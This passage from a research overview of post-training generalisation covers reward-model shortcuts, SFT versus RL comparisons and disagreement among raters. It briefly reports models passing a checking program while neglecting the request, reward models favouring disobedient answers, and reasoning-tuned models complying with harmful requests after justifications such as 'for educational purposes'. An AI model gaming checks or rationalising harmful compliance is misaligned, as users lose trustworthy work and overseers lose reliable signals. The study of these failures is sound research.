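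To separate the format from the task, researchers made a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that the model could learn only the format from it. At the start of training, the real and the shuffled data pushed the model's weights in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity near 1). By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The model first learned to write "True" or "False", and later learned when to write each.

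Their remedy has two stages. First they freeze the model and train a short string of adjustable numbers placed in front of the input, so that the string learns most of the format. Then they freeze the string and fine-tune the model with it attached. They remove the string for tasks with another format. A model trained this way on true-or-false questions got better at summarising, while a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered "True" when asked for a summary.

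Modern assistants train on far more varied formats and rarely fail so crudely, but they can still follow a convention learned in fine-tuning instead of the instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested strong models on eight kinds of instruction that ask for the opposite of what fine-tuning usually rewards, and the models often followed the usual convention.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

A model can also learn to rely on a question's grammar instead of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with much the same grammatical pattern.

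The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, using a distinctive sentence pattern for each type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern. It still gave the original answer for 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer. When they put the facts into a pattern from a different subject, without changing the meaning, accuracy fell to 40%. The model's answers depended more on the pattern than on the meaning. Complete nonsense was less effective than the Paris example suggests, though. With random words in the usual pattern, the model gave the original answer only 13% of the time.

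It is less clear whether this affects models in ordinary use. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on classifying the mood of tweets, and counted a prompt as "familiar" if the model had answered its original wording correctly. GPT-4o got 69% right on reworded versions of familiar prompts and 36% on reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar prompts were ones it had already failed on, so it would probably do worse on rewordings of them whatever the cause. The researchers call the result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o's training included the dataset.

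### What reward models learned in GENIES

RLHF can pass a reward model's shortcuts on to the assistant. In 2023 Clymer and colleagues tested reward models built from LLaMA-30B on the 69 distribution shifts they had assembled for GENIES. For each shift, they trained the model on one type of instruction and tested it on another.

Reward models often transferred well between unrelated subjects. One trained to judge answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. This result alone does not show that the model had learned to recognise whether a response follows the instruction.

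Other shifts tested this by separating instruction following from the things that usually accompany it. When the prompt gave an instruction but mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the reward models often scored the disobedient response higher. They also often scored the accurate response higher when the instruction asked for an incorrect one, and they favoured responses that repeated common misconceptions.

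Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models' choices with those of an untrained baseline, the original LLaMA picking the more predictable response. The reward models tended to do well on the same shifts as the baseline (r = 0.7). They agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples but chose the right response, as they had been trained to do, on only 66%.

There was little evidence that the reward models had learned to prefer predictable text, although that preference would have worked fairly well in training. The more predictable response was the right one in 78% of the training data for shifts such as those between subjects, and in 67% for shifts designed as traps. If the models had learned this preference, they should have shared more of the baseline's mistakes when predictability was a better guide in their training data, but the relationship was weak (r = 0.2). Question difficulty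 alone does not explain the failures either, because models trained directly on the test tasks did well on most of them.

The researchers suggest instead, on only weak evidence, that models more easily learn features during fine-tuning that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. This would fit a later result by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which a model's initial tendencies determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours it learns, but that result concerns a much simpler mathematical model.

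Increasing model size from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters improved transfer between subjects but not performance on the traps, and the larger models shared more of the baseline's mistakes. High in-distribution accuracy did not guarantee better transfer either. On the 15 hardest shifts, a standard fine-tuning method reached 94% accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of data, compared with 86% for a method that reads the model's internal activity more directly. The second method transferred better, with a differential elicitation of 12% against 4%, but it still did no better than chance, or barely better, on six of the 15 shifts.

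### Newer reward models

More recent studies confirm that pretraining influences what reward models prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every possible one-token answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

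To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The difference between them shrank early in training but was still present after about 77,000 comparisons. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. People's choices in the training data were evidently consistent with more than one set of values, and which set a reward model learned depended on its base model.

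*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined another bias, in which text added before a prompt or response changes the preferred answer. The main source here seemed to be the training data instead, because the base models differed at first but their preferences became similar after reward training. This is compatible with the earlier finding if pretraining matters most where the comparisons provide little guidance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the training data contained a slight tilt towards certain superficial features, and the reward models exaggerated it.

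Evidence on predictable text suggests that it has a modest effect on rewards. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how far rewards depend on whether a response is typical of a particular language model. Typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in rankings on average, and between 4% and 16% for individual models. However, both papers tested familiar style and did not repeat the GENIES traps.

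Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing, which makes shortcuts easier to spot. *R-Align* (2026) compared these reasons with reference explanations and found that even GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes picked the right response for the wrong reason, though more capable models did so less often. This is more encouraging than the GENIES result on size, but it covers only the reasons behind correct choices, not cases where a shortcut leads to a wrong one.

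Reward models that judge images together with text can be much less accurate on data from unfamiliar sources. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), their accuracy averaged 91.4% on data from the training source and 68.1% on data from other sources. The researchers traced part of this drop to models that relied on only the text or only the image. One reward model scored 100% on data from the dataset it was trained on and 47.8% on another dataset, which is worse than guessing.

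### Does fine-tuning overwrite general features?

A model that learns a narrow rule may also lose other abilities. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its score on a standard maths test rose from 40.0 to 69.2, while its score on commonsense questions fell from 77.6 to 30.1.

To see what had changed inside the model, they trained a crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of two models using one shared set of features. For each feature they calculated

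NRN = ‖W(tuned)‖ / [‖W(base)‖ + ‖W(tuned)‖]

where ‖W‖ measures how strongly the feature contributes to a model's activity. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, 1 means that only the tuned model uses it, and 0 means that only the base model does. Most features were close to 0.5. But SFT had produced many features near 1 and left a noticeable number near 0, so it had added specialised features and abandoned some general ones. Reinforcement learning on the same data changed far fewer features and left the commonsense score at 76.1, a contrast that matters in the wider dispute over SFT.

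How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's internals depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on four separate tasks. The model's raw internal activity was nearly identical before and after, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. When Chopra compared sparse-autoencoder features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, and some of the affected features were unrelated to the task. Some of this drop may be measurement error, since the autoencoder was trained on the original model and autoencoders can become less accurate after fine-tuning.

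*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths shifted only a small share of the features by much. A few large changes could disrupt particular abilities while leaving the overall activity looking almost the same.

What a model learns also depends on the fine-tuning method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In Llama 2, LoRA mostly changed the first few words of each sentence and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed the wording throughout and made the answers less accurate. Many of the errors contained words from training examples on similar subjects.

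None of these measurements distinguishes a lost ability from an unused one. The model that answered trivia questions with "True" may still have known the answers, and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) notes that overspecialising in a format can leave deeper knowledge intact. The commonsense score of 30.1 could reflect lost knowledge or a poor fit with the test's format. If the maths model's score returned to about 77 after brief retraining on a few hundred commonsense questions, that would suggest the model had kept most of the knowledge.

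## Does reinforcement learning carry over better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has often carried over better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in direct comparisons, but several of those comparisons gave SFT less data, less training or worse data than it could have had. With enough suitable data, SFT has matched RL on tests of reasoning. There is much less evidence about ordinary instructions, and most of it comes from models released in 2023.

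### What each method optimises

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his 2026 course on fine-tuning, expresses SFT and RLHF in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = average of log P(y) − log Q(y), over responses y drawn from P

SFT minimises KL(data‖model), so its loss is large wherever the data contain a response that the model finds unlikely. RLHF draws responses from the model itself and maximises

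average reward − β · KL(model‖starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The ideal solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the retailer's starting model answers a question about a late parcel wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in a chatty style 40%, and correctly in a terse style 10%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.5, the ideal solution gives wrong answers 12% of the time, chatty correct ones 70%, and terse correct ones 18%. Chatty correct answers are still about four times as common as terse ones, because the reward is the same for both. If the staff who wrote the SFT data were always terse, SFT would push the terse share towards 100%, changing the style along with the accuracy.

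This suggests one reason RL might transfer better. It changes what the reward requires and otherwise stays close to the starting model, so it may disturb fewer of the model's other abilities. Another proposed reason is that in RL the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, whereas SFT can train it to write things that its existing knowledge doesn't support. A third is that RL training data is more varied, because the model usually makes several attempts at each prompt, while an SFT dataset often contains only one answer.

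### Reddit posts, news articles and multi-step instructions

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained the model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts for SFT and 64,000 comparisons for the reward model, then tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they used the released AlpacaFarm models and two out-of-distribution tests. The requests in AlpacaEval come from other public collections. Each request in Sequential Instructions has several steps, such as listing the contents of a first aid kit and explaining why each item matters.

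| Out-of-distribution test | Win rate against reference answers | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | RLHF higher | Similar |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF higher | Similar |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF higher | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF has a higher win rate than SFT on every test, but a clearly smaller gap between familiar and new data on only one. These results are compatible because if both models lose the same number of points on new data, RLHF's lead over SFT is as large there as on familiar data. Equal gaps therefore mean that RLHF's improvement over SFT transferred in full, and a smaller gap for RLHF means that its lead grew. When GPT-4 compared the two models' responses directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, even though the gaps had looked the same.

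The comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of the same information, because RLHF started from the SFT model and also used people's comparisons of responses, which SFT never used.

The result on news also depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about RLHF's lead on news.

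RLHF also made summaries of the same post much less varied. The team had each model write 16 summaries per post and scored how much they differed. With the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, the score for variety of phrasing was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, and the score for variety of meaning was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. Summaries of different posts were about equally varied under both methods. A stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model didn't help, because it reduced both quality and variety. On instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety between the two methods, though their measures were designed for shorter texts. Low variety would hardly matter for questions about delivery charges, but it could be a problem if the retailer wanted ten different product descriptions.

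### When the reward model meets unfamiliar prompts

A reward model can be wrong about prompts unlike those in its training data, and RLHF then trains the assistant towards the wrong answer. In the ideal solution, if the reward model scores a bad response 0.1 higher than a good one, the odds of the bad response rise by a factor of exp(0.1/β). That factor is about 7 at Kirk and colleagues' setting of β = 0.05, and a mistake of 0.5 would raise it to about 22,000. Real training stops before reaching the ideal solution, but longer training moves the model closer to it.

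In their summarisation experiment, the reward model seems to have generalised from Reddit posts to news. It agreed with people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, where people also agree less with each other. The researchers also tried "best-of-16", in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 had the same generalisation gap on news as SFT alone. The gap should have been larger if the reward model had become much worse at choosing, so the drop in performance probably came from the SFT model that wrote the summaries.

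But a good news summary has much the same qualities as any other good summary. The GENIES reward models described earlier also transferred well between subjects, but often failed when following the instruction conflicted with being accurate or agreeable. The retailer would face a similar conflict if it added customers' questions to its RL prompts but kept a reward model trained on staff comparisons. That reward model would give higher scores to answers with the back-office steps for cancelling an order, so each round of training would make customers more likely to receive them.

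DPO does without a separate reward model but doesn't avoid the problem. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

DPO uses the right-hand side as the reward and trains the assistant to give preferred responses a higher value. The assistant's own probabilities therefore serve as its reward model, but it still learns what to prefer from people's comparisons. In its usual form, DPO learns only from prompts for which someone has compared two responses. RLHF can also train the assistant on other prompts, though its reward model may misjudge the responses to them.

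Lambert notes that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to this kind of over-optimisation, although a model can still pass the program's checks while neglecting the request, as it can with output constraints.

### New rules in a card game and a navigation task

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on two tasks and changed one rule in each for testing. In the make-24 card game described earlier, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed instructions for a route through a city and had to answer with compass directions in training and with "left", "right" and similar terms in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and a version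 with images.

| Test under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card game scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. RL improved all four scores and SFT reduced all four. But RL's improvements in the card game were small, and about 85% of the games were still unsolved.

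Lambert describes the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% as SFT destroying spatial reasoning that the base model already had. The Sokoban experiment with renamed moves suggests a less drastic explanation, because the model there still played well after SFT but kept using the old names. A navigation model that answers "north" when only "left" and "right" are allowed will fail even if north is the correct direction. Converting its compass directions into turns and rescoring the answers would show how much spatial reasoning it had kept.

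Chu and colleagues kept the rule fixed throughout training, which encourages a model to ignore it. Varying the names during SFT removed most of the problem in Sokoban, so these results are strong evidence against SFT on data with a single fixed rule, but weaker evidence against SFT in general. The two methods also differed in more than their objectives, because in RL the model could revise its answer over several attempts, with written feedback from a checking program. RL also needed an initial round of SFT, because otherwise the model's output format was too unstable for it to learn.

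### Giving supervised fine-tuning as much data

RL trains on far more responses than SFT does when both use the same prompts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with RL on 17,391 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning.

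For SFT, they first used one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 pairs in total. The answers came from a larger model (Qwen3 14B), from the model they had just trained with RL, or from a mixture of the two. All these versions did about as well as RL on maths but worse on the other tests. The last column of the table is recalculated from the individual scores, leaving out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

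| Model | Average of 12 tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on a mixture (30% and 70%) | 40.1 | 44.5 |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%, which is too low for ignorance to explain. The marking program probably failed to find most of the answers, perhaps because the model had learned to present them in the format used for maths or ran out of space before finishing. Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, this model trails RL by 3.0 points instead of 8.8, and the mixture almost matches RL with only about 15,000 examples.

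Answer format may have inflated the gain from RL as well. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, again no better than guessing, and RL raised that to 45.7%. Three of the twelve tests, including MMLU-Pro, account for about four-fifths of RL's total improvement, while five tests changed by at most a point. Marking the answers under both strict and tolerant rules about format would show how much of the improvement was in reasoning.

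Hou and colleagues then used as many responses for SFT as they had for RL, about 138,000. Some 98,000 of these ended in a wrong answer, but including them still helped, possibly because they contained useful intermediate steps. SFT on the RL-trained model's responses now averaged 43.7 on the twelve tests, practically the same as RL. Replacing a tenth of the responses with ones from the larger model raised the average to 44.4, which is 0.6 points above RL. They trained each model only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

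The source of the responses mattered at least as much as their number. With about 138,000 responses from the larger model alone, SFT averaged 36.7, achieving 29% of the gain from RL. The successful versions depended on a model that had already been through RL, so they show that SFT can copy the benefits of RL, but not that a developer could have skipped RL. In a repeat with Qwen3 8B, SFT on the larger model's responses came closer to RL, averaging 39.7 against 42.5.

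### Training for longer

Some studies may also have stopped SFT too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but had improved little in coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. These scores then recovered, and after eight passes they were above the base model's. Responses became much longer early in training, then shortened as the scores recovered.

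The quality and form of the solutions also made a large difference. The team compared solutions with full reasoning to the same solutions reduced to their final explanations, and to lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath collection.

| Test | Base model | Full reasoning | Final explanations only | Lower-quality solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 |
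| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| Output constraints (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval, reward score) | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 | −0.45 |

This is one of the few recent experiments in the dispute that also measures instruction following. Training on full reasoning gave the highest scores in maths, science and coding, but training on the short explanations gave better results on IFEval and AlpacaEval. For another base model, InternLM2.5 20B, full reasoning reduced the IFEval score from 51.1 to 46.9. A training method that transfers from maths to science may therefore not help a retailer with customers' letters.

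Weaker models improved little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning but not its useful steps, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Training on full reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after generating a justification such as "for educational purposes". These experiments compare versions of SFT with the base model, so they show that SFT can transfer well, but not whether RL would have transferred better.

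Ren et al. and Hou et al. seem to disagree about whether repeating training examples helps. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, Ren et al. got better results from eight passes through 2,500 examples than from one pass through 20,000 (59.9% against 46.8% in science). Hou et al. got better results from many different responses than from repeated passes through fewer of them. This may be because a model needs several passes to learn long reasoning from a much larger model, but less repetition to learn from responses close to its own.

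### Testing the proposed reasons

There is good evidence that staying close to the starting model helps a model keep its existing abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor*, as Lambert summarises it, found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot about older tasks (R² = 0.96). Among the solutions that earned a high reward, RL tended to find ones close to the starting model, and the paper attributed this entirely to training on the model's own outputs. That would explain how RL can preserve old abilities without an explicit KL penalty. Many recent systems, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5, don't use one, and neither did Hou and colleagues' RL runs.

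A more tightly controlled experiment casts doubt on the role of the model's own outputs. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They changed three things independently:

- whether the small or the large model wrote the responses used in training
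- which direction of the KL divergence measured the difference between the models
- the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights

The best accuracy was 72% with the small model's own responses and 73% with the teacher's. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points with either set of responses. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points. The lower rate also left at least 85% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher rate.

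These findings fit the idea that small changes preserve old abilities, but they suggest that a low learning rate can preserve them without training on the model's own outputs. When SFT and RL are compared at different learning rates, an apparent advantage of RL may therefore come from the learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues did find one advantage of training on the model's own responses. Models trained this way did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, although the advantage did not reliably last through later RLVR. The experiment also used a teacher that gives detailed guidance on every token, which ordinary RL doesn't have.

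Another way to stay close to the base model is to change the SFT data. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes shifting expert answers towards what the base model would be likely to write. SFT on the altered answers could transfer better and cause less forgetting than either ordinary SFT or RL, on science, maths and open-ended expert questions. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that responses from the RL-trained model, which started from the same base model, were more useful than a larger model's. But closeness mainly explains why a model keeps its existing abilities, not why practice in maths would make it better at planning.

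A greater variety of methods in the training data may explain some of that improvement. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in the maths solutions, and it identified 138. Larger SFT datasets contained more of the rare ones. When they left the rare methods out of training, the model used them less on MMLU-Pro, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. This shows that a model carries methods from maths into other subjects, but these counts don't measure how much the rare methods improved its overall score.

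RL also selects its own training problems to some extent. In common versions, a problem teaches the model nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With success probability p and G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this is about 8% when p is 1%, 57% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 50%. RL therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this kind of selection and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap.

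Since developers usually apply SFT before RL, the variety of the SFT data can also affect how much RL achieves. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned two copies of OLMo 3 7B on the same number of correct puzzle solutions, one set with varied reasoning and the other with similar reasoning, then applied identical RL to both. Each copy had eight attempts at each test problem. On puzzle types that appeared in RL but not in SFT, the copy trained on varied solutions had a solve rate 16.9 percentage points higher. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved.

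A likely reason is that, after varied practice, a model can solve more problems at least once, which gives RL something to reinforce. Another pair of models provides only weak support for this. Before RL, the one trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 maths problems, compared with 30 for the other. All these tests involved puzzles, maths or program simulation. If the same holds for customer service, the retailer should collect several good ways of handling each kind of complaint, rather than many examples of one standard reply, before starting RL.

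## Does a model tuned on some people's judgements suit other people?

A model tuned on some people's judgements suits other people if they want much the same things. If they don't, a single model that has no information about who is asking will disappoint many of them, and more data from the original group won't help. People agree on a lot, such as wanting correct answers, but recent surveys have also found plenty of disagreement, much of it between people in the same country.

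### InstructGPT's new raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT to GPT-3, its base model, about as often as the training raters did. The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions.

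In a second experiment, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on comparisons from four of them and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about 88% of the improvement over guessing carried over to new raters.

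Neither figure could have been close to 100%, because training raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score about 73% if raters were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% if every comparison were equally contested.

The new raters were fairly similar to the training raters, however. The training raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test of how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. The new raters did not take the test but came from the same vendors. In the reward-model experiment, even the group left out of training had passed the screening and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Neither experiment covers people from other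 countries, or people who use the assistant for their own purposes rather than being paid to judge it.

The comparison with GPT-3 was also an easy test, because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it, and even people with very different tastes would prefer an answer. A harder test would have people from another population choose between two competent responses that differ in tone, caution or values. OpenAI called the experiment preliminary and said broader groups of users needed more study.

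### What a shared reward model learns when raters disagree

An ordinary reward model has no data on who made each comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that it therefore learns an average over raters, as if a single person held the average opinion. Suppose the retailer's staff compare two replies to a complaint about a late parcel. Reply A briefly gives the new delivery date, while reply B also apologises at length and explains the delay. If 60% of staff prefer A, the model learns to score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

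RLHF then exaggerates this majority. In the ideal solution described earlier, with β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A by about 3,300. The assistant will give almost everyone reply A, even though four in ten raters preferred B.

Now suppose that only 30% of the public prefer A. The table compares several policies the assistant could follow.

| Policy | Staff who get their preferred reply | Public who get their preferred reply |
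|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 30% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Always B | 40% | 70% |
| The reply each person prefers | 100% | 100% |

More comparisons from staff would only make the 60% estimate more precise. A larger reward model would predict staff choices better, and longer training would make A more certain, but neither would show that the public prefers B.

Collecting comparisons from the public would raise the public's success rate from 30% to 70%, because the model would switch to B. Raising it from 70% to 100% would require knowing which reply each person prefers. If the retailer wants one model for both groups, A is the better choice only while staff make up more than two-thirds of the people asking.

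Varying the answer at random doesn't solve the problem either. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that picks between the two at random leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

They also derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With m raters who each judge n pairs, and with m large, the limit is roughly proportional to

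√[(V_within/n + V_between)/m]

Here V_within is how much the error varies between comparisons by the same rater, and V_between is how much the average error varies between raters. As with the earlier test sets, more comparisons per rater shrink only the first term. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But the derivation assumes the raters are a random sample of future users. The retailer's staff are not a random sample of the public, so hiring 1,000 more staff raters would improve its model of staff but not of the public.

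A shared reward model has an advantage when everyone has the same preferences. Distinguishing between raters then adds complexity without improving the predictions, so a model that does so may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Evidence from PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening message, received responses from up to four models and rated them from 1 to 100.

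No model came close to satisfying everyone. Among US participants, even the most popular model received the top rating 45% of the time when it was one of the four options. Choosing at random would give 25%, so participants shared some preferences, but most preferred another model.

Rankings also changed by region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could have done badly in a region because of what people there asked. Topic choice can't explain all of the disagreement, since people still rated responses differently when their prompts were practically the same, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

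The team then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for others. They drew panels of participants, found the model that each panel rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited various groups. In the United States, all-male panels tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did slightly better than mixed ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

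Participants disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values than about how important it was for it to be factual, fluent and helpful. Reflecting their values scored an average of 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. The other three qualities averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16.

PRISM probably overstates disagreement about ordinary requests, because the researchers asked participants to make two-thirds of their conversations about personal values or controversial subjects. It may also understate disagreement worldwide, because all participants spoke English and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain.

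### Differences between groups and between individuals

A larger survey suggests that people's preferences between models vary more with age than with politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their choice. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Magistral Medium ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

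Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences in taste, or chance, could move them several places. There was more agreement at the top, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and led on all five qualities that people judged. A company choosing one model for everyone would have had a clear choice, even though not every age group had the same favourite.

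*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares countries on the same requests, using a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each. Language models generated the responses, and the researchers selected some of them to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and a secular outlook.

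Preferences varied widely within every country, but they did not vary significantly between countries on the two dimensions of values that the team analysed. Some of the variation within countries must be due to chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. Even if everyone had chosen at random among three responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, individual averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Scoring each person separately on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the variation was stable.

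Surveys of values, by contrast, find clear national differences. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict whether a person came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe from their answers to questions about values. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. These countries are a more varied group in some ways, and the questions were about values directly rather than about responses from an assistant.

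The two results are also more compatible than they look, because many small differences can together identify a person's country. Suppose people in one country have a 60% chance of answering yes to each of 41 unrelated questions, and people in another have a 40% chance. If the countries are the same size, nationality explains only 4% of the variation in answers to any one question. But a guess at someone's country based on whether they mostly said yes would be right about 90% of the time.

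Other personal details are also weak predictors of individual opinions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, a 2026 analysis of the European Social Survey, used five demographic traits to predict people's answers within each of 30 countries. The median correlation between predictions and answers was 0.21, so these traits typically explained about 4% of the variation. Preferences about assistants may be more predictable than social attitudes. If they aren't, a separate model for each age group or region would leave most disagreement unresolved.

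*Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that participants from the same country agreed with each other least about scenarios set in that country. This may be because they knew how much opinions vary at home, or because they relied on shared stereotypes when judging scenarios set elsewhere.

### How ordinary comparisons can hide disagreement

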